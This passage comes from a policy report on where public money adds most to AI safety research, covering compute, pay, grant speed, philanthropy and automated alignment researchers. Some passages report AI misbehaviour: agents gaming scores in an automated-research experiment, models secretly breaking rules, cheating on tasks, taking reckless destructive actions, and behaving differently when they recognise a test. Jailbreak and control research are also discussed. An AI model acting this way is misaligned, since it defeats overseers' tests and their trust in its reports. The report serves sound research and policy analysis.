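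None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Research on this has since picked up. Bo and colleagues point to recent large experiments on emotional reliance and flattery. OpenAI took part in one of the first, a four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab in which nearly 1,000 people used a chatbot and reported on their loneliness and dependence. The companies therefore neglect the subject less than they did in early 2025.

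### How much AI research is about safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety research made up about 2% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022. A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with only two of the three conferences held so far that year. Interpretability was the largest subject among the safety papers over the whole period.

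This growth weakens the argument that alignment and interpretability deserve public money because hardly anyone works on them. But it doesn't show who paid for the work, since company employees and academics with public grants publish at the same conferences. The two counts also use different definitions of safety, so comparing 2% with 8.3% would overstate the growth.

### What paper counts miss

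Companies keep some of their research secret. A paper on how to stop attacks may help attackers, and a method that makes a model both safer and more capable may help competitors. Robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, so companies probably do more of it than the ten published papers suggest. Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The company may have held work back for competitive reasons.

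Other work goes straight into products. If engineers find that a chatbot gives women worse career advice, they may retrain it or add a filter and never write a paper. Companies routinely use moderation and filtering, but Strauss and colleagues found just four papers on them. They also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which often include tests for bias and dangerous abilities.

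A search can miss published work. Delaney and colleagues admit that their count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is misleading. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed the papers because their titles lacked the search terms or their first authors were from elsewhere. Citation counts can also be unreliable. Strauss and colleagues had no citation figure for OpenAI's main paper on training from human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations, more than they recorded for all of Anthropic's research.

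Counting papers also makes expensive research look neglected. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI. A funder that spent $300,000 on each kind of work might get 300 computational papers and one study of people, so the paper count would not reflect the equal spending.

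Secrecy also complicates additionality. Suppose a company has found a good defence against jailbreaks and told nobody. A government that pays a university to find the same defence is duplicating the research, but other companies and their users will still benefit from the published result. The important question for a government is therefore whether a company would have both done the research and published it.

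### The Singapore Consensus and the published agendas

Research agendas show what companies and governments intend to do, including work that may never become a paper. The *Singapore Consensus* offers a common way to sort them. A committee of eight scientists drafted it from existing lists of priorities, including those of UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented in writing and at a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. The final version has three groups of research:

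- Assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyber-attack or studying its effect on users' mental health.
- Development covers deciding what a system should do, building it and checking that it does this. Most alignment and interpretability research belongs here.
- Control covers monitoring a finished system and stepping in when it misbehaves. This group also includes tracking AI across society and preparing institutions for disruption.

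The three companies set out their plans in 2025: Anthropic in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and OpenAI in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The table compares the main subjects of these plans with those of Britain's Alignment Project and DARPA's AI Forge.

| Agenda | Assessment | Development | Control |
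|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests of abilities and alignment | Interpretability, oversight, resistance to jailbreaks | Monitoring of untrusted models |
| Google DeepMind | Tests of dangerous abilities | AI-assisted oversight, robust training, interpretability | Monitoring, limits on access, security |
| OpenAI | Tests that inform release decisions | Training models to follow rules, oversight that scales | Layered safeguards, human control |
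| Alignment Project | Tests of human oversight | Mathematical and economic theory, interpretability | Monitoring and attempts to defeat it |
| AI Forge | Not a main subject | Interpretability, robustness, goals that match intent | Sandboxes, tracing agents' failures |

The companies and the public programmes have similar research priorities, partly because the committee built its categories from several of these organisations' own lists. This similarity makes it hard to justify a grant by its heading. "Interpretability" appears in four of the five rows, and the word alone doesn't show whether public money would add anything.

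The projects under these headings differ more than the headings do. The Alignment Project invites experts in cryptography, complexity theory and economics to work on problems that may take years to affect a product. AI Forge seeks methods that suit military missions. Anthropic wrote its list partly for outside researchers, so the list may include some subjects on which the company wants help.

All five agendas give little space to several subjects in the *Singapore Consensus*, including field studies of inequality, polarisation and mental health, ways to trace harmful models as they spread, and preparing institutions for AI accidents. Google DeepMind explicitly set aside what it calls structural risks, which arise from many people and AI systems interacting. Other programmes cover some of these subjects. UK AISI has given grants for research on AI in hospitals and financial markets, and Anthropic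 publishes data on which jobs people use its models for.

The *Singapore Consensus* is less useful on bias and privacy. It does not cover narrow tools such as hiring software, and privacy appears mostly as something to measure or protect while monitoring users.

Song and colleagues argue that companies can cooperate on some safety advances because these offer a "minimal competitive edge". If no company would win customers by having a better list of serious AI accidents, rivals lose nothing by compiling one together. They say the same about thresholds for unacceptable risk, reviews of companies' safety procedures and warnings that a new model could help criminals. They make an exception for techniques that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, because those techniques may be too sensitive to share.

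A company has little reason to pay for work that gives it no edge over competitors, so an accident database might still need public money. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), its organisers held a second meeting that May to encourage companies and governments to spend more on safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities, so they evidently still think investment is too low.

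### Why companies choose these subjects

A company can't easily release a powerful model without testing it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies under which they test models for dangerous abilities and respond to what they find. Regulators increasingly expect such tests too. A company that develops its own tests can also shape them, perhaps to suit technical details outsiders can't see or to make them easy for its models to pass.

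A company has less reason to look for problems after it releases a product. Its records of conversations could show that the product discriminates, leaks secrets or manipulates people, and plaintiffs could use that evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues note that Anthropic built Clio, a tool that finds patterns in people's conversations while protecting their privacy, but used it only for its own app and not for businesses that build products on its models, where Anthropic's safeguards may be missing.

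Some harms also come from the features that make a product popular. A chatbot that learns from users' approval can learn to agree with them, because people like hearing that they are right. If the company makes the chatbot more candid, some users may leave. The company therefore has more reason to study flattery privately, to avoid a scandal, than to publish how common it is.

Studies of people are slow as well as expensive. Researchers who answered Bo and colleagues' survey rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by money and finding participants. Respondents in every discipline said they would value doing more of these studies than they do now. Many companies and non-profits also lack the ethics committees that universities use to approve such research.

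But universities also have reasons to avoid studying people. Some junior researchers told Bo and colleagues that their supervisors had discouraged such studies. One described a colleague who wanted to give up large human studies and go back to building benchmarks, which take a few months. A government that gives universities more money for "AI safety" may therefore get more benchmarks. If it wants to know how chatbots affect people over a year, it will probably have to ask for that research specifically and pay for the participants.

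Anthropic wrote most of the 19 interpretability papers in the 2024 count, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may be due more to the company's history and values than to ordinary business incentives. A field that depends on one company could shrink quickly if that company's leaders changed their minds, as OpenAI's leaders did about their Superalignment team.

### Where public money is likely to add most

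| Field | What companies do | What public funders do | Where little work is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Training from feedback, oversight, tests before release | Theory and control in the Alignment Project; military uses at DARPA | Accidents involving several companies' agents; long-term effects of feedback training on users |
| Interpretability | Studies of their own models' internals | AI Forge; NSF grants for explanation tools | Whether the results help auditors, doctors and others decide better |
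| Bias mitigation | Tests in system cards, few papers | Horizon Europe's topic on bias; far less from the NSF than before | Bias in deployed chatbots, measured from real use |
| Privacy | Methods for protecting data in their own products | Standards; secure access to public records | How to protect small groups without hiding unfair treatment |

An official can roughly compare grants by estimating how likely companies are to do the same research anyway. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a company will soon do and publish a $1 million project on training from human feedback, but only a 10% chance for a $1 million project on the theory of debate. On average, a grant would add $200,000 of research in the first case and $900,000 in the second. The feedback project is the better use of the money only if its results would be worth more than 4.5 times as much as the debate project's.

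Public funding adds little to research on making chatbots more helpful, reducing false statements, or protecting a company's own data. It probably adds a lot to theory, research on multi-agent accidents, and long studies of people. Interpretability is harder to judge because companies and conferences now produce so much of it. A grant to look for more features inside a chatbot may add little, while one to test whether those features help an auditor find a fault would probably add more. In the United States, public funding for bias research would add more now than in 2022, because the government has withdrawn and companies have not obviously taken its place.

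Safety evaluations are an exception, because having a second team do the same work is useful in itself. A company may design tests that its own models will pass, and outside evaluators it pays may go easy on it. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and charities to support evaluations no matter how much companies spend on them. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) similarly argue that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and counterbalancing private interests.

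How much research a grant adds also changes as a subject matures. Delaney and colleagues' 2024 count found no papers on control from the three companies, so a grant for it would probably have paid for research that no company was about to publish. Now that companies have adopted the idea, a grant for the same kind of monitoring would add much less.

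## Whether researchers outside the companies can contribute

Gaps in company research justify public grants only if people outside the companies can fill them. Sceptics say universities lack frontier models and computing power, can't match company pay, and work too slowly for a subject that changes every few months. These objections are all at least partly true, but they matter much more for some kinds of research than for others.

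### Computing power

Universities can train small models but not frontier ones. In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University worked out that four high-end chips could train a language model with one billion parameters in 18 days. The same year, xAI switched on a data centre with 100,000 chips of a similar class. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448, which researchers in every subject share. It is the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource, a public scheme that gives researchers computing time. The government has promised to expand the scheme twentyfold by 2030, which would give it roughly the computing capacity xAI had in 2024.

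The American scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), has supported over 800 projects since its pilot began in 2024, according to the NSF. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes one in which doctoral students at the University of Utah tested whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, are still reliable and trustworthy. Safety researchers share the scheme with researchers from every other science, and a count of projects doesn't show what the projects produced.

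The NSF is putting more money into the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), but little of it will buy chips. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) says it will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 14 hours in the second quarter of 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since the $35 million pays for organisation and support, while companies and other agencies supply most of the computing. The NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, but it intends to pay for coordination, training and courses, and expects states, universities and donors to help provide the machines. NAIRR still lacks permanent legal status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

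FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports that Ellen Zegura, who runs the NSF's computing directorate, accepts that the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful computing. She wants researchers to have the next level down, close enough to the frontier that a good idea can move from a small test to a large one. That level of computing would be enough for much safety research.

| Research | What it needs | Whether a university can do it |
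|---|---|---|
| Proofs about debate or differential privacy | Mathematicians | Yes |
| Testing a chatbot for bias | Ordinary paid access | Yes |
| Retraining a small open-weight model | A few chips | Yes |
| Studying the inside of a very large open-weight model | One or more servers with eight chips each | Often through a shared facility |
| Changing how a frontier model is trained | The company's model and thousands of chips | Only with the company |
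| Measuring harm in customers' conversations | The company's records, or volunteers who share theirs | Usually only with the company |

### Access to models

Open-weight models make up for much of outside researchers' lack of access to closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. A university team can retrain an open-weight model, study its internal computations or remove its safeguards, none of which it could do through a company's website.

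The largest open-weight models still need expensive hardware. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip holds 141. A team therefore needs at least five of these chips to load the model, and more to do anything useful with it.

Even with a four-month lag in ability, outsiders can't study everything companies were doing four months earlier, because they can't see the training data, failed versions or monitoring systems around a closed model. Companies may also use a new model internally for some time before releasing it, which an estimate based on released models would miss. The founders of Resolution, a new alignment laboratory, expect companies to keep some frontier models from the public for long periods and share them only with outside groups that have invested heavily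 in security. A three-person university team would struggle to meet that condition.

### Pay

Taufer and colleagues report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. Industry pay has risen sharply since then. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. The US National Institutes of Health's minimum salary for new postdoctoral fellows, which many American universities follow, was about $62,000.

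Averages like OpenAI's don't show the large differences between employees, and shares can lose their value. Even so, a public funder could double academic salaries and still lose anyone who mainly wants money, so it has to attract people who want something else, such as freedom to choose their problems. Daniel Murfet, for example, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment theory at Timaeus, a small research group.

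### The time from call to publication

Companies can start an experiment on the day someone thinks of it, while applicants to the Alignment Project had to wait for a funding decision. The AI Security Institute closed applications on 10 September 2025 and planned to decide between 5 and 19 November. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 163 days after the deadline, though some applicants may have heard earlier.

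In those 163 days the leading companies released at least seven major models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6; OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex; and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At that rate, about 16 more would appear during a one-year project.

A university that wins a grant usually has to hire someone before the work can start. In the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), one applicant complained that starting within two weeks of the decision left no time to recruit. The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last 4 to 6 months and that others last 6 to 24. A team that took three months to hire could lose half of a six-month project.

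If a team won one of the longer grants, hired in three months and then worked for a year, it would finish in May 2027, almost 22 months after the call opened on 30 July 2025. It could put its results online immediately, but a conference or journal would take several more months to review them.

This delay matters a great deal for a study of how to jailbreak one model but hardly affects a theorem about debate. The funder is partly responsible for the delay, because the wait between the deadline and the announcement was longer than the estimated lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. A faster decision might therefore have helped applicants more than access to a closed model.

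Private funders can be much quicker. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, describes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* how it approved $10 million for an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A government would find that speed hard to match, because it owes every applicant a fair chance and has to account for its choices. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 800 applications to read, while Coefficient Giving was dealing with one mathematician, the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman. But a government could keep a small reserve for quick grants and run its main competition more slowly.

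### A university method that companies adopted

Developers now use at least one alignment method that began at a university. To teach a chatbot to give better answers, developers show people pairs of answers and record which answer each person prefers. In the older approach, engineers train a second model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need the second model.

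DPO compares the chatbot with a frozen copy of itself from before this training. Take the probability that the chatbot gives the preferred answer, divide it by the probability that the frozen copy does, and call the result r₁. Let r₂ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The chatbot's implied probability that a person would prefer the first answer is then

p = r₁^β / (r₁^β + r₂^β)

and training raises p for the choices that people actually made. The number β controls how far the chatbot must move away from the copy to reach a given p. At the start both ratios are 1, so p is 0.5. If β is 1 and the chatbot becomes twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, p rises to 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8.

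The Stanford team tested DPO on models with at most six billion parameters, work that a good university can easily afford. Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, released in April 2024, less than 11 months after the paper appeared.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is good evidence that outsiders can contribute, but weaker evidence for the value of public funding. It simplified an approach that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed by 2017. It also improves products, so a company might well have found it soon afterwards anyway. A method developed at a university may also owe little to government grants.

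These doubts apply less to research on control, which aims to contain a model that is trying to do harm. When the UK AI Security Institute began working on it, no developer had such defences in place, so one team invented some and another attacked them. A non-profit was also working on the problem before it was a normal part of any company's product. Geoffrey Irving, until recently the institute's chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind.

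Theoretical work also suits outside researchers, because a proof takes little computing power, though testing whether it applies to real models may take much more. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who won an Alignment Project grant, are working on a training procedure whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could help engineers better predict what kind of model they will get. According to the AI Security Institute, they plan to test it "at meaningful scale". A grant that covered only their salaries would not pay for those tests, which are the part of the work most likely to persuade a company.

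### Government institutes

Governments can also do independent research by employing researchers themselves. The UK AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, large computing resources and priority access to leading models, so it avoids several of the problems universities have. It has advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, which is good pay for the British civil service but far below what the companies offer.

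Government researchers can also influence policy directly, a chance an academic might wait years for. In his first few days in government, Irving helped check the technical wording of the 2024 Seoul Commitments, in which AI companies promised to manage severe risks.

When Irving left Google DeepMind for the institute, he expected to advise on policy, not do technical research, because he thought most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside companies. He now calls that "a bad take". Work that involves full-scale reinforcement learning, or full access to the internals of the newest models, is still easiest to do at a company. But he thinks company researchers come to see their own part of the work as the important part, and that their safety efforts cover a fairly narrow range of strategies. He has an interest in this view because he has since founded an independent laboratory, but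 he reached the view after working both inside and outside a company.

### Resolution and the new philanthropic money

In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus were starting a non-profit called Sequent. Its founders soon renamed it Resolution. The founders include Irving, Murfet, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the institute's alignment team. They are setting up in Berkeley, with some staff in London and Melbourne, and hope to have 40 to 80 people within two years. Irving says he left the institute to move back to California for family reasons.

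Resolution's researchers want reasons to trust a system before anyone builds it, and they think the companies' mostly experimental work won't provide them. One aim is to prove that a training method such as debate would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough data and training time. The proof would depend on assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy, so other researchers would run experiments to find out how much of the result holds in practice. The founders admit that every one of their approaches could fail.

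Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has promised $108 million and will add $52 million if Resolution hires well and needs the computing power. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The full $160 million is more than four times the £27 million that the Alignment Project spread over about 60 projects. Resolution will pay well above academic and non-profit rates, but it won't match the shares that companies offer and doesn't plan any large training runs.

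Theoretical research may not stay cheap. Resolution's founders want AI systems to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, and they may try to raise over $1 billion if this works. If they are right, theorists without a large budget for AI models may soon fall behind those who have one.

The British government lost its chief scientist and much of the team that ran its main alignment fund, which may be part of the reason the fund has not had a second round. A team of 20 whose members stay for two years on average has to replace ten people a year. A government that trains alignment researchers should plan for this turnover, for example by making sure that a grant programme can continue when the people who designed it leave.

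Britain can still benefit from having trained the researchers who left. Irving still advises the institute, and Resolution intends to publish its work unless it could be misused, so Britain can use the published results without paying for them. The money may not create the British jobs a minister wanted, but it still largely serves the aim of making AI safer.

Philanthropy also affects how much public money adds. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, which is more than the NSF requested for all its AI research. Some of this money will go to training and advocacy. Donors can also change their minds, a particular risk for Resolution because Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. But an experienced alignment researcher with a good plan now has a decent chance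 of private funding, so a government grant to that researcher adds less than it did in 2024. Coefficient Giving's announcement doesn't mention bias or privacy research.

Alignment research is also now short of people more than money. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution's founders admit that they may make this worse by hiring experienced researchers from other groups, and they don't plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring. Governments could help train those people, since they already fund doctoral students and postdocs. But someone who starts a four-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2031, too late to help if the founders are right that superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

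### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems may be able to do some of the work themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported an experiment in which AI agents beat human researchers at one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported a much broader test. Teams of agents looked for ways to retrain small open-weight models to avoid ten failures, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks, social bias and privacy violations.

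Each team had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's work for up to 48 hours.

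The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests, so a method that did nothing on one test scored zero overall. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

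For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest between the agents and people, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. They add that the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck. Suppose every method, human or automated, really closed 20% of the gap, and measurement error was typically three percentage points. Luck alone would make the best of 150 automated attempts appear to close about 28%, and the best of four human ideas about 23%.

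The retrained models also became somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases. On five of the failures they lost between 9.5 and 12 points, and the check for lost abilities was too coarse to rule out drops of that size. The monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that re-ran the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from those attempts.

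The larger limitation is that every failure in the experiment already had a test. Without a test, the agents have no score to improve, and Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous failures to be new or too rare for anyone to have written one. The researchers also work with or for Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents, so other groups should repeat the study. Anthropic has released the software so that they can.

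### Whether to buy computing or pay for posts

Computing looks cheap in the study, where an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Five agents working on one failure for 48 hours would cost $960. If a chip costs $4 an hour to rent, 150 half-hour training runs would add $300. The total of $1,260 is about what one researcher would earn for eight hours' work on a single idea, but it excludes the cost of scoring the methods and building the tests.

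But the agents relied heavily on what people had already published. On power-seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, mostly Stanford's DPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. One of the tests for racial bias draws on a 2004 study by two university economists, who sent employers résumés with different names. If governments stopped paying for this kind of work, the agents would eventually have less to build on.

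The best mix therefore probably includes both people and agents. Suppose an agency has $1 million a year and a postdoc costs $100,000. If it hires nine postdocs instead of ten, it can buy 25,000 hours of agents' work with the remaining $100,000, which is likely to contribute more than a tenth postdoc would. If it spends everything on agents, nobody will design new tests, notice cheating or decide which failures matter. Agencies should also be wary of buying machines with the computing money, because Taufer and colleagues warn that chips bought once soon become obsolete. Credits avoid that problem.

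In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A university couldn't repeat this experiment, whatever its budget, because Anthropic hasn't released the unfinished version. It could, however, repeat the agents' work on small models for all ten failures for about $12,600 at the prices above, plus the cost of scoring.

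A government is better placed than a university to negotiate that kind of access, and the UK AI Security Institute already has some for its own staff. It could try to use a secure facility to extend this access to the researchers it funds, who would submit experiments and receive only the results. OpenSAFELY already works this way with medical records. Companies would still have to agree, and they might insist on approving each experiment, so the contract would need to protect the researchers' right to publish what they find.

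## What past research in each field has delivered

Researchers have worked in all four fields for about a decade or longer, so an official can look at what each has made possible and whether public money contributed much. Governments rarely check this themselves. NITRD's progress report on federal AI research marks an X for every agency that put "some level of effort" into a goal, which doesn't show what the effort achieved. FAS thinks the United States has made "relatively little progress" on problems named in the government's 2019 research plan, such as how easily attackers can fool AI systems.

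### DARPA's explainable-AI programme

Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA paid about a dozen teams to build systems that could explain their outputs to users. One result was RISE, a method from Boston University that shows which parts of an image mattered most to a classifier's answer. It covers random parts of a photograph thousands of times and records how the model's confidence changes. If confidence in "sheep" falls whenever a patch covers the animal's head, the head was important to the answer. The method works on almost any image classifier because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

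DARPA also tested whether explanations helped people. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough, and helped most when the AI was wrong. The effort of reading explanations could also make performance worse.

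The programme's most lasting contribution may have been to the study of models' internals. DARPA helped fund *GAN Dissection* (2018), in which David Bau and colleagues at MIT found the units in an image generator that drew trees. When they switched those units off, the generator produced similar scenes with fewer trees. Interpretability researchers still switch off parts of a model to see what they do, and Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric lets them do this on large language models.

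### Sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's change of course

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so reading the units one by one explains little. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would solve this. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal values as a long list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then has to rebuild the original values from the few that are not. Researchers name each feature, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at which texts activate it. Anthropic found tens of millions of features this way.

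In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that they were giving this work lower priority. They had tested it on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that the detector had never seen. They compared it with a linear probe, which multiplies each internal value by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Learning the weights from labelled examples takes little computation.

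The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the 4,046 training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the 3,850 unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also got worse when it had to use the autoencoder's reconstructed values, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information. The autoencoder's one success was revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

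Smith and colleagues changed course partly because of this test and partly because other teams had found that autoencoders did badly at removing knowledge from models and at steering their behaviour. The few successes seemed contrived. Smith and colleagues still considered autoencoders useful for exploring data and suggesting hypotheses, but thought the field had invested too much in them.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a different conclusion from the test. He argued that the result was not really about autoencoders, because even a perfect list of features might not make a better detector. The result made him expect somewhat less from interpretability in general, since a simple classifier had done the job without anyone understanding the model. He mentioned a similar result from Anthropic's experiment with a model that had a hidden goal, where searching the training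 data by meaning was a good alternative to examining the model's internals.

Both readings suggest that funders should ask applicants to name a practical task and the simplest rival method, because an autoencoder can improve for years by the field's own measures without becoming more useful. DeepMind's team has adopted something like this rule. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards work it could test on today's models.

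### The "global workspace" and system cards

Anthropic published a more encouraging result in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a model's internal state makes it more likely to use, either immediately or later.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for each position in the text, and at the last layer it multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score for every word it could produce next. The researchers measured how a small change to h at a middle layer would change the last layer, both at that position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. Apart from some rescaling,

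word scores = W × J × h

The averaging removes effects specific to one text, leaving the model's general tendency to put an idea into words.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens also detected "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens detected "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it detected "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these ideas, the model sometimes misbehaved in ways it had not before.

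Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these internal ideas to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and control. When the researchers suppressed the ideas, a model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and they warn that the lens is approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only ideas that match a single word or word fragment, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. A word on the list is also weak evidence of a motive, since "panic" could refer to a character in the story the model was given.

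Companies now report results from interpretability methods in their system cards. Anthropic says in the Claude Mythos 5 card that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity suggests it registers these actions as transgressions at the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test, it found "modest increases" in certain kinds of misbehaviour, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

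Testers could not have done this when DARPA's programme ended in 2021. But a company is still examining its own model, and finding a problem this way doesn't fix it. Public money seems to have played little part in these latest results. The lens refines an earlier tool, the "logit lens", which a blogger published under a pseudonym in 2020.

### Alignment failures that have become rarer

Alignment researchers have greatly reduced several known failures. In 2022, OpenAI reported how often its models made up information when they were supposed to rely on a supplied text. In 2025, it worked with Apollo Research, a testing organisation, to train a model to reason about rules against deception before acting. The same year, Anthropic built filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

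| Failure | Before | After | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up information not in the given text (OpenAI, 2022) | 41% | 21% | No significant improvement on bias |
| Secretly breaking rules in tests (OpenAI's o3, 2025) | 13% | 0.4% | The model recognised tests more often |
| Giving in to jailbreaks (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025) | 86% | 4.4% | 24% more computing; one outsider later found a jailbreak that worked on every question |
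| Cheating on computer tasks when told not to (Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, 2026) | 31.6% | 3.8% | Two different models, so the cause is unclear |

Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less prone to flattering users or making things up than Sonnet 4.6 was. But it discourages or lectures users slightly more, and a business that deploys it can misuse it a little more easily by giving it harmful instructions.

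The most worrying remaining failure is that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Sonnet 5 mentions that it may be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and Mythos 5 sometimes recognises one without mentioning it. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 5%. If its successor recognises 95%, they will measure 0.5% and may report a tenfold improvement, even though the successor is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

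The attack on Hugging Face and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also suggest that alignment is unfinished. Every failure in the table already had a test, as did those that Anthropic's automated researchers reduced.

Companies did most of the work behind these figures, although university researchers contributed methods such as DPO. Public money has mattered more for independent testing. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any harmful request, in every system it tested. Finding one took its experts about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Outsiders would have had less reason to believe a similar figure from a company.

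### Privacy from theory to the census

Differential privacy has the clearest path from theory to public use. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith published the central idea in 2006. Two of them worked at Microsoft and two at Israeli research institutions, so neither industry nor government was solely responsible for it.

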